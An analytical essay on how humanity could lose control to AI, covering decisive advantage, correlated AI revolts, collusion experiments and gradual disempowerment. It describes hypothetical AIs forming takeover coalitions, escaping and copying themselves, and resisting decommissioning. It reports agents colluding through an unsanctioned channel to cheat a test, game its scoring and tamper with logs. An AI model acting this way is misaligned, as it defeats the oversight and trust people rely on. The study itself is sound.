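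A decisive advantage can also come before it is too late. In the earlier case of a democratic state that gains one and never uses it, citizens could still vote the government out, so they would have a great deal of influence over what happened next.

Someone who believes that people lose control only when one actor becomes able to take over can accept nearly all of this. They can say that the loss still happens when an actor gains a decisive advantage, and that the point of no return is the last moment when anyone could have prevented it. How much Kokotajlo's argument weakens this view depends on who "we" are. He means the people working to reduce AI risk. If they lose their influence, governments, companies and voters might still restrain AI, in which case humanity would not have lost control.

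The argument would go further if "we" meant all of humanity. Suppose nothing that people could realistically do would lead to a future they want. They might go on holding elections and running ministries for years, but they would seem to have no control left over the future. They would have irrecoverably lost human control, in the working sense of the term, before any actor could take over the world.

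Kokotajlo's examples do not quite show this happening. In all three, people could still physically stop AI development if they acted together, but they cannot agree to do it. In one, nobody can convince the rival developers in time. In another, too many people profit from the AI economy to slow it down. In the third, public debate is too hostile for people to take a warning seriously. Whether it is too late for humanity as a whole depends on how likely people are to agree while agreement would still help. That is harder to judge than the balance of power, and optimists and pessimists about politics can reasonably disagree about it.

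In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo argued that an actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress was fairly gradual. By the time he reviewed the essay in January 2021, he had found a serious mistake in his model of technological leads. He also wrote that he now focused less on decisive advantages and more on points of no return that AI might bring about, and that the old debate might no longer be very relevant.

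At the time, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible disaster was a version of one Christiano had described, in which many automated systems fail together. Kokotajlo suspected that "failure" was a euphemism for powerful AI systems deciding that the time had come to defect and forming a coalition to overthrow the human order, as people do in a coup or a revolution. No single system in such a coalition would need a decisive advantage of its own.

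## The view that several AIs can hold the advantage between them

If a group of AI systems could overthrow people together but not individually, watching for one actor to pull ahead would miss the danger. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith says that people could come to depend on a group of AIs choosing not to overthrow them, just as they could with one dominant AI, even if the group's members never communicate.

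### Four types of decisive advantage

An AI agent has what Carlsmith calls a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. A set of agents has a *coordination* advantage if they are able to organise a joint takeover and it would succeed. A set has a *correlation* advantage if people would be disempowered should all of its agents seek power in harmful ways, each acting on its own. A correlation advantage is short-term if the agents would all have to do this within a relatively short period, and long-term if people would be disempowered even when the attempts were spread over a relatively long one.

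| Type of advantage | What it would take to end in disaster | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | One agent tries to take over. | Plausibly avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to every single AI. |
| **Coordination** | All the agents in the set try, and they work together. | Harder, because people will probably rely on other AI agents to hold any one agent back. |
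| **Short-term correlation** | All the agents in the set seek power within a short period, perhaps with no contact between them. | Harder still, because cutting off contact between agents does not prevent it. |
| **Long-term correlation** | All the agents in the set seek power at some time within a long period, perhaps with no contact between them. | Easier than the short-term type, because people have more time to notice and correct each attempt. |

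The last column is about whether AIs will ever get such an advantage, not whether they will use it. Any society that relied heavily on AI would be in serious trouble if all its AI systems turned on people in the same week, so a short-term correlation advantage is hard to avoid. But this advantage leads to disaster only if very many systems make the same choice at about the same time.

The type of advantage also depends on what counts as one agent. Carlsmith tends to treat several AI systems as a single agent if they share a lineage, such as copies or updated versions of one model, and are working towards the same outcome in the world. Two copies that each care only about their own survival are two agents. So are two AIs from different companies that happen to want the same thing, just as two friends with the same altruistic values are two people. A million copies of one model could therefore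 hold a unilateral advantage if they were all working towards the same outcome.

Carlsmith doubts that there will be a clear point at which an AI becomes able to take over. Any attempt would have some probability of success, and that probability might rise a little with each successive AI system.

### How restraining one AI can empower several

Carlsmith expects coordination advantages because eventually only other powerful AIs may be able to keep one AI from gaining a unilateral advantage. People might need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, or a second AI to supervise an AI assistant whose work nobody understands. A country facing an army run by AI might need one of its own. In each case, people protect themselves from one AI by giving power to another. The AIs on all sides may then together have more power than people do, and if they can coordinate, they have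 a coordination advantage.

Carlsmith thinks people will probably come to need such agents if AI development continues unabated. He is not certain, partly because defence may be easier than attack in some fields.

Carlsmith also concedes a gap in the argument, which is that even if people do rely on many powerful agents to restrain one another, those agents may lack a private channel for coordinating. He therefore thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, and that researchers have neglected it. He is less hopeful that it would work against highly superintelligent agents in settings that people cannot follow.

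Being able to talk might not be enough for the AIs either. Those with different goals would have to agree on how to divide the world and, like Bostrom's human conspirators, each would have to trust the others not to exclude it once the fighting was over.

### Six agents with a tenth of the power each

Suppose, as a toy case, that power is measured in points that add up, and the side with more points wins. Six AI agents with different goals have 10 points each, and people have 40. An agent that revolts alone faces the other 90 points and loses. If all six revolt together, they beat people by 60 to 40. No agent has a unilateral advantage, but the six have a coordination advantage if they can organise themselves.

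People are safe if two of the agents fight on their side, since they then have 60 points against 40. If only one does, the sides are level at 50. An agent that merely refuses to join the revolt helps less, because the other five still beat people by 50 to 40.

*The polarity problem draft*, an essay on whether a world with one superintelligence would be safer than a world with many, argues that one advantage of having many is that people may survive even if most are not aligned, as long as enough of them are. With only one, people's chance of survival is roughly the chance that it is aligned. In the toy case, if each of the six agents independently has an even chance of being loyal, the probability that at least two are loyal is 57 in 64, or about 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single AI. But if the developers all used similar methods and the agents share the same flaws, they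 might be loyal or disloyal together, and the probability would fall to 50 per cent. Having many AIs also helps very little if alignment usually fails. If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of being loyal, the probability that at least two are loyal is only 11 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single AI.

People might also survive by bargaining. The essay compares them to small states that gain influence by joining coalitions, though in the toy case they are better placed than a small state. If the six agents and people join a coalition one at a time in random order, the decisive member is the one that takes it past 50 points. People are decisive when they join third, fourth, fifth or sixth, which happens four times in seven (57 per cent). That is well above their 40 per cent share of power, so they are a valuable ally for any agent that wants to defeat its rivals.

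People would lose this position if their share became much smaller. If they had 10 points and each agent had 15, any four agents could defeat everyone else combined. People would be decisive only when they were the fourth to join, which would happen one time in seven, so they would matter no more than any single agent.

### Separate failures that add up

The six agents could overwhelm people without forming a coalition. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways an AI catastrophe could happen. In one, people gradually lose influence to systems that pursue easily measured goals. The other ends in a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems that seek influence stop behaving as intended at around the same time. He argued that a catastrophe would probably not come from one malicious system quickly gaining a decisive advantage over humanity.

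Such systems could emerge from ordinary training, in which developers search through huge numbers of possible systems and keep the ones that perform well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would perform well too, because doing good work is a way to get influence. Testing might not detect it, because if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, a system seeking responsibility does best by seeming straightforward. Christiano did not know how common this would be. He thought training might produce systems that roughly did the right thing before they were sophisticated enough to seek influence this way.

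At first these systems are useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company might run off with the money, or an automated law enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid being decommissioned. People deal with these failures one by one, and if they do it very well, they may never have a medium-sized disaster to warn them of the larger danger.

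In Christiano's scenario, people eventually depend on so much automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together. The systems then have more to gain from being in control after a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. He expected the breakdown to start in a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, the others would fail in turn as they met situations unlike anything in their training, and frightened people would make things worse. He thought this would differ from an ordinary accident because powerful influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards and people probably could not get rid of them.

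Humans could also lose control without visible destruction. Military leaders might find that their automated forces ignore an order, and then that their attempts to respond fail in the same way. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers and then wanting to reverse the change. He said that almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AIs, would oppose the reversal.

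Carlsmith cites Christiano's essay in his discussion of correlation advantages and adds that one revolt could set off others. If one AI visibly tries to seize power, other AIs may join in, even without having communicated beforehand, because they want a share of the gains or expect to be worse off if people defeat the first one.

A shared trigger matters more than how rebellious each agent is. Suppose each of the six agents in the toy case has a 10 per cent chance of revolting in any given month, independently of the others. All six will revolt in the same month about once in a million months. Now suppose they never revolt in normal times, but a crisis comes once every hundred months on average and gives each of them a 90 per cent chance of revolting. Each agent now revolts in only 0.9 per cent of months, but all six revolt together about once every 190 months, more than 5,000 times as often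 as before.

The time between attempts also matters. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from its developer and copying itself across servers in one country, and an unrelated AI later doing the same in another. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have fully recovered from the first, but if they are only a few days apart, people have to deal with both at once.

However, agents that have not coordinated may fight each other, and then the 60 points in the toy case would not all count against people. Carlsmith allows for this and thinks people could be disempowered anyway. That seems right if each agent seizes something people cannot do without, such as a power grid or an army. But people would have a better chance against six warring agents than against an alliance, because some of the six might want human help.

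### Acting before anyone can win

Rivalry gives AIs another reason to act at about the same time. An AI with no rivals would do best to hide its aims until it was sure of winning. Sotala pointed out that this changes if two AIs could each take over given enough preparation, because the longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first.

For example, suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of success if it acts now. If it waits a year, it will have a 30 per cent chance, but only if its rival has not acted by then, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the rival will have. Waiting gives it a 3 per cent chance overall, so it does better to act now, although it will almost certainly fail. An AI might also break away from its makers without trying to take over the world, so that it could resist a stronger AI that might try to.

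An AI that acts this early has no decisive advantage, but it may have a major strategic advantage, which Sotala defines as enough power to seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill at least ten million people. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many poorly aligned and fairly weak systems turn on humanity because each thinks that another AI may be more capable. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

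People are still in control at the end of that scenario. Sotala worried that the damage could weaken institutions and make cooperation and long-term planning harder, so that the next AI to go wrong would do more harm. The attack might also be the kind of crisis that Christiano thought would set off a correlated failure. But an attack by an AI too weak to win would be as clear a warning as people could hope for, and it might well lead them to shut down many of the systems that had not yet revolted. Rivalry among AIs therefore makes early attempts more likely but gives people a better chance of surviving them.

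### Whether different models fail in the same way

The difference between 89 per cent and 50 per cent in the toy case came entirely from whether the agents' flaws were independent. Nobody can test superintelligent agents for this independence, but researchers have measured how often existing language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, make the same mistakes as one another.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one set, this happened 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. Across 349 models on the other set, it happened 42 per cent of the time, against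 13 per cent for random guessing.

Models from the same company agreed with each other more than other models did. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern holds, the most capable systems, which people would most want to use as checks on each other, will be the least independent.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a trick question can lead two unrelated students to the same mistake. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They ran 38 models five times on each question in ten sets of test questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. They then scored the pair's shared failures on a scale where 0 is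 the level expected by chance and 1 is the highest possible.

They also measured how similar the models were by running a separate collection of open-ended responses through a file-compression program, which can shrink two texts further together than apart if they share patterns. Shared failures averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore roughly halve the excess of shared failures, although Tieman and Markou did not build such a system to check. Their correction also hides part of the danger, because it attributes much of the agreement to the question when nearly every model gives the same wrong answer. A weakness that every model shares is the worst kind for people who rely on models to check one another.

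Shared errors already make AIs less reliable at supervising each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their answers correct when they repeated its own mistakes. An AI monitoring another might miss a dangerous flaw for the same reason.

However, these studies tested for gaps in knowledge and reasoning, and nobody knows whether models' goals go wrong in similarly correlated ways. The results are a good reason not to assume that agents from different companies will fail independently, but they don't show how likely a correlated revolt is.

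### Whether AI agents collude unprompted

Carlsmith's gap concerns agents that have no approved way to make a plan together, but such agents may sometimes be able to coordinate without making a plan. Two people who have to name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking will often succeed by choosing one that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions of this kind from an earlier experiment, where groups of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered them.

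When told simply to pick an answer, the models in the main comparison gave the same answer more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to miss answers that stood out for cultural reasons. Models from the same family gave matching answers more often, while longer reasoning did not help. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which agents choosing between two meaningless options came to agree, although they got no reward for it.

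In these games nobody loses anything by agreeing, whereas partners in a takeover could gain by betraying each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to a takeover. They had AI agents act as competing sellers who set prices over many rounds. Each seller could gain in the short run by undercutting the others, but all would earn more if prices stayed high. They told the agents to maximise profit and did not mention collusion.

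| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two focused on long-term profit | 22% |
| Three focused on long-term profit | 36% |
| Four focused on long-term profit | 11% |
| Five focused on long-term profit | 3% |
| One focused on long-term profit, one on short-term profit | 10% |
| Two, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two, one running a larger model than the other | 21% |

Collusion mostly broke down as the number of sellers grew, and it weakened when sellers had different time horizons or unequal information. That is good news for people in the six-agent case. A difference in ability did not weaken collusion, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues ran most of the experiments on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that is now far behind the best, so stronger agents might be able to sustain collusion among more sellers.

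In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents would collude against their own team. Agents worked together on jobs such as allocating software tasks or transferring hospital patients, and the researchers gave two of them a private channel without suggesting that they misuse it. For 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair did better relative to its teammates with the channel than without it. An AI judge found clearly more collusion in the pair's messages for only 2 of the 19.

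Eleven out of 19 is weak evidence on its own. If the channel had made no difference and each model's result had been equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would have risen about a third of the time. A private channel also lets two agents communicate more, which could help them even if they don't intend to collude. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage, which would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times. This suggests that the agents were able to collude when told to but were much less inclined to do so unprompted. Monitoring the private channel significantly reduced collusion, which supports Carlsmith's idea that people can defend themselves by making coordination harder.

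An incident outside the laboratory is more worrying. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Between 7 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used an unsanctioned shared channel. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then worked together for days on ways to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

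This makes it harder to rely on the gap in Carlsmith's argument. Keeping agents in separate environments did not stop them from finding each other and cooperating on a project that nobody had approved. But their task was easier than that of partners in a takeover, because cheating could help every agent at once, leaving no gains to divide, and they all came from one company. If they were copies of one model with a common aim, Carlsmith would count them as a single agent.

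### An advantage that nobody can use

Carlsmith admits in a footnote that a correlation advantage stretches the notion of a decisive strategic advantage "somewhat", because AIs that have not coordinated may not be following a coherent strategy.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" fits a coordination advantage fairly well. A group of agents that could adopt a common plan is close to being one actor, and becomes one if it acts on the plan. Agents with only a correlation advantage cannot dominate the world individually or decide to do it as a group. After a correlated failure, they might go on fighting each other for years without any of them becoming dominant. It is more natural to say that people are vulnerable than that these AIs have an advantage. Similarly, a bank can fail if enough customers withdraw their money in the same week, but nobody would say that the customers have a strategic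 advantage over the bank.

Carlsmith uses the term this broadly because in each of his four types, people's safety depends on what AIs choose to do, and anyone deciding whether to deploy more AI systems would want to know about all four.

But under the broad usage, AIs have a decisive advantage whenever their separate actions would disempower people. It is then true almost by definition that people cannot lose control to power-seeking AIs until some AIs have such an advantage, and this does not help anyone foresee the loss of control. A government that followed Bostrom's advice and watched for a project about to pull far ahead would see no danger in a world of six evenly matched agents.

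The broad usage also applies to many harmless groups. Carlsmith notes that some sets of people already have something like a coordination or correlation advantage. Everyone aged between 20 and 40, for example, could presumably overpower everyone else, but nobody worries about it. He asks how much this lack of worry depends on people's values and how much on other things that might not hold for AI. People in their twenties and thirties have parents and children outside the group, do not think of themselves as a side, and could never keep a plot that size secret. AI agents might have none of these restraints. A group's power to win is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows how likely its members are to act together.

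If only an actor that can pursue a strategy as a unit can hold a decisive advantage, then people could irrecoverably lose control through a correlated failure even though no actor held such an advantage. Carlsmith's argument would then support this possibility, which sceptics deny, even though he describes it in terms of decisive advantage. All four of his types still require AI systems to seek power, so even the broadest use of the term excludes any loss of control in which AI systems never seek power.

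## The view that people can lose control without anyone gaining it

People might lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none sought power. Companies, governments and individuals might keep choosing AI over people because it was cheaper, faster or better at the job. Each choice could be sensible for whoever made it, yet together these choices could leave people with little influence over how the world runs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a plot among AI systems. They think the loss of influence could be permanent and might end in human extinction.

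### Why societies serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments shape humanity's future. At present they broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep these systems in line with human interests. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot work without human labour and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and willing.
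3. If the systems came to need people less, both kinds of influence would weaken.
4. These systems already reward some behaviour that is bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so when one stops serving people, others may follow.
6. If several of them drifted away from human interests together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

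The need for human labour is easy to overlook because every society has had it, and nobody has seen how a state would treat people it did not need. Even a tyrant needs people to grow food, collect taxes and guard the palace, and a regime that fails to meet their basic needs eventually collapses.

Kulveit and colleagues' closest historical comparison is the rentier state, whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Because it does not depend on taxpayers, it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. This supports the third claim only up to a point. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. A state that had automated those jobs too would have even less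 reason to listen to its citizens, and Norway's experience is weak evidence of how its institutions would cope with that.

### The economy, the state and culture

Today, most people earn money by working, and companies decide what to produce based on what those people buy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move into other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers might otherwise have moved into.

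A company that insisted that humans choose its investments and suppliers would lose business to rivals that used AI to decide faster. AI workers also cost little to copy, never tire and are exempt from the minimum wage. People might stop training for work they expected AI to take over, which would make them easier to replace. As people lost jobs and income, their strikes and boycotts would matter less.

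Wages might not give much warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists' work, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete.

Governments need citizens for more than taxes. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh law leniently. An automated army or civil service might do neither, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. A government that disliked these changes might still accept them for fear of falling behind other countries.

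The argument about culture is that if AI systems wrote, recommended and even consumed much of the world's culture, harmful ideas could survive without human followers and spread faster than people learned to resist them. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread mainly because it fascinated people, so it is a weak example of culture escaping human selection.

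### How pressure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to keep another in check can give the first more power over people. If AI took most jobs, for example, a government could tax the companies that owned the AI and pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem, but people would depend more on the state, which would no longer need their taxes. Similarly, a state that protected its citizens from manipulative AI by regulating what they could read and watch would gain a great deal of power over what they believed.

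Companies can also influence the laws and public attitudes that might otherwise restrain them. The tobacco industry used its money to do this for decades, and companies that profited from replacing people could do the same. Each success would make them richer and better able to lobby for the next change.

A government could reduce people's dependence by giving them shares in AI companies instead of an allowance. But people would still rely on the state to protect their property, and ownership may not preserve influence when an economy is changing quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

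### Growing richer with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may live well but have a shrinking influence on events, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

People's share of spending can shrink even while the amount they spend grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people direct 70 per cent of all spending and AI systems direct the other 30 per cent. After inflation, human spending grows by 2 per cent a year and AI spending by 15 per cent. Twenty years later, people spend almost 50 per cent more than before, and most of them might feel that things are going well, but their share of the total has fallen to about 17 per cent.

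Land would be a problem, though, because nobody can make much more of it. If its price rose in line with total spending, people could afford only a quarter as much land as before, despite being richer in other ways. The same could happen with energy or raw materials. People might have unlimited entertainment and still find food and housing hard to afford.

The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment also applies outside the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Absolute disempowerment in politics could mean laws too complicated for anyone to follow without AI, or a government that treated human involvement as a security risk.

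On this view, people can lose control to AI without anyone having a decisive advantage at any stage. The AI systems work for many owners, and no system could defeat the rest. The owners do not control the process either, because a company that stopped automating would lose its customers to one that continued.

A decisive advantage could appear later. Citizens might become unable to remove a government with automated police and soldiers. That would not give the government power over other countries, but it might then conquer them. The AI systems would probably also gain Carlsmith's correlation advantage once they ran the armies and power grids, but people could lose their influence without any rebellion.

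### Companies that trade with one another

A few years earlier, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had described how competition could push people out of the economy. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is about processes that tend to continue no matter who carries out each step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained that roles such as producer and consumer account for these processes better than the particular companies or people who fill them.

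Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere might be easier than persuading one member to leave it. Similarly, shutting down one reckless AI company might achieve little if others were ready to take its place.

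The main story in the essay, the "Production Web", starts with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that managers can hand over nearly all their work to it, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, because they can make deals faster that way. Eventually they can supply one another with everything they need. They replace their remaining workers, who leave with generous payments.

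For a while, people benefit from plentiful, cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. Courts cannot easily rule against the companies, because competition law mainly addresses harm to consumers and prices are low. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone badly wrong, the factories are too well defended and too important to daily life to shut down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

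Critch then changes the details, but both new versions end as badly as the original. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the other, banks automate as well, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more business and boom, so the stricter ones either relax their rules or decline. Governments could then stop the companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

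The variations illustrate what Critch means by a process that does not depend on who does what. But Critch chose this ending each time, so the variations are not evidence that competition would be strong enough to produce it.

It is also unclear why the companies would stop serving their owners. Critch explains that training has given them opaque objectives that only roughly amount to maximising production, which sounds like ordinary misalignment. An AI that did what its company's shareholders wanted would presumably not use up their drinking water. But a board could also lose control of an obedient AI by telling it to stop waiting for approval, because rival companies had already told theirs to.

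How far competition would push people aside depends on how much including them slows a company's growth. Suppose two automated companies start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other pays its human owners enough to reduce its growth to 9.9 per cent. After fifty years the second company is only about 4 per cent smaller, so it can easily afford to support its owners. But if waiting for human approval reduced its growth to 5 per cent, it would be about a tenth of its rival's size. Competition might therefore let people keep an income while removing them from decisions, which is closer to relative disempowerment than to Critch's ending.

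At the start of the Production Web, no company has a decisive advantage and governments could close any of them, but by the end the companies together can resist all of humanity. In a faster version of the story, automated organisations have, within about a year, sent armed drones to pressure some national leaders to give up nuclear weapons, and the three that are expanding fastest agree to divide the Earth between them. This combined power is close to Carlsmith's coordination advantage, although it arises from trade and competition instead of a plan to overthrow people.

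### Dependence that is hard to undo

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper mainly about national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn of a similar "erosion of control". Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their account, companies first use AI for emails and routine administration, and later let it manage departments and supply chains too complex for any person to follow. Everyone then needs more AI just to keep pace with other people's AI.

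This leads to what they call "irreversible entanglement". People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching off the AI would destroy their livelihoods. A country that removed AI from its military would likewise be at the mercy of those that had not.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare dependence on AI to society's reliance on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But people still control the grid they rely on, because they decide who runs it, how much to charge and what to use the electricity for. They would lose control of AI systems if they could no longer redirect or replace them without losing the services they provide. This is more likely with AI than with electricity, because AI would make many of the decisions itself.

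The same paper calls a decisive advantage a "strategic monopoly". People's control can erode without one. Countries, for example, automate their armies because their rivals are strong enough to threaten them.

This is a problem for the paper's main proposal, that states should threaten to sabotage one another's attempts at a monopoly in order to deter them. Even if deterrence worked, several rival powers would remain, each with a reason to hand more decisions to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues do recognise that keeping military command under meaningful human control is a separate hard problem. If deterrence failed, a state whose economy and army depended on AI might gain a monopoly, but by then its citizens might have little control over either.

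### Many small harms and one trigger

Institutions could also fail outright. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. Under the *decisive hypothesis*, the catastrophe would be a sudden, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI. Under the *accumulative hypothesis*, many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until another shock made it collapse.

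"Decisive" here describes how abruptly the catastrophe happens, which has little to do with whether anyone has a decisive strategic advantage. An actor might need decades to build such an advantage, and a sudden catastrophe could happen without one. Critch imagines two countries that each set up a system to answer any attack with total retaliation. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the final decision does not help if they have orders to retaliate and the system gives them a false alarm.

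Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", named after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Household devices give criminals a way into important networks. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

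An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Nobody trusts official information, so governments struggle to restore order. Automated systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under conditions they were not built for. Countries preoccupied with their own emergencies cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

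Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most of them later recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that a collapse could be global than that it would be permanent.

Nobody in this scenario has a decisive advantage, and everyone ends up weaker. A state that had kept its power stations and AI systems running might gain one afterwards, since it could dominate neighbours that had lost theirs. If no state did, it is doubtful that people would have lost control *to AI*. A collapse that destroyed electricity grids would also shut down data centres, and the survivors might be desperately poor without being under any AI's control. Kasirzadeh's account is the clearest example here of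 a catastrophe without a winner, but it is not the clearest example of AI displacing people.

### Workers' and consumers' shares

If AI is already replacing people in the economy, workers should be receiving a smaller share of income. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American GDP had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Bureau's measure covers only business output, not all of GDP. But the Bureau's own series has also fallen, from about 65 per cent in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

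Labour's share has recently declined faster than usual. According to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the share was 1.8 per cent lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is a fall of about one percentage point, compared with an average of roughly a sixth of a point a year since the early 1950s. In the third quarter, the share was 1.6 per cent lower than a year earlier.

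AI may be partly responsible for the long decline in workers' share of national income, but the figures do not show how much it has contributed. GDN Online, a news site, attributes the decline to factors such as weaker unions and globalisation. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly over the past five years, a period that began before AI could do much office work.

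A falling labour share also shows only that more income is going to the owners of capital, who are still people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Those figures would come much closer to measuring human control.

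Consumer spending is even harder to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 70 per cent of American GDP and treat this as a sign that the economy mostly serves human wants. But in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, the share reached 81.8 per cent in 1932, during the Great Depression, and fell below 54 per cent in 1942, during the Second World War. People did not control the economy better in the Depression, and during the war a human government chose to build weapons instead of consumer goods. The series, which covers 1929 to 2024, also ends too early to show any effect of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

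### What people hand over to chatbots

The evidence is more direct for the personal decisions people delegate to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They used AI to look for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

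Severe cases were rare. According to a summary by Anthropic, the most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact, occurred in roughly one in 1,300 conversations. Each of the other kinds was less common but occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

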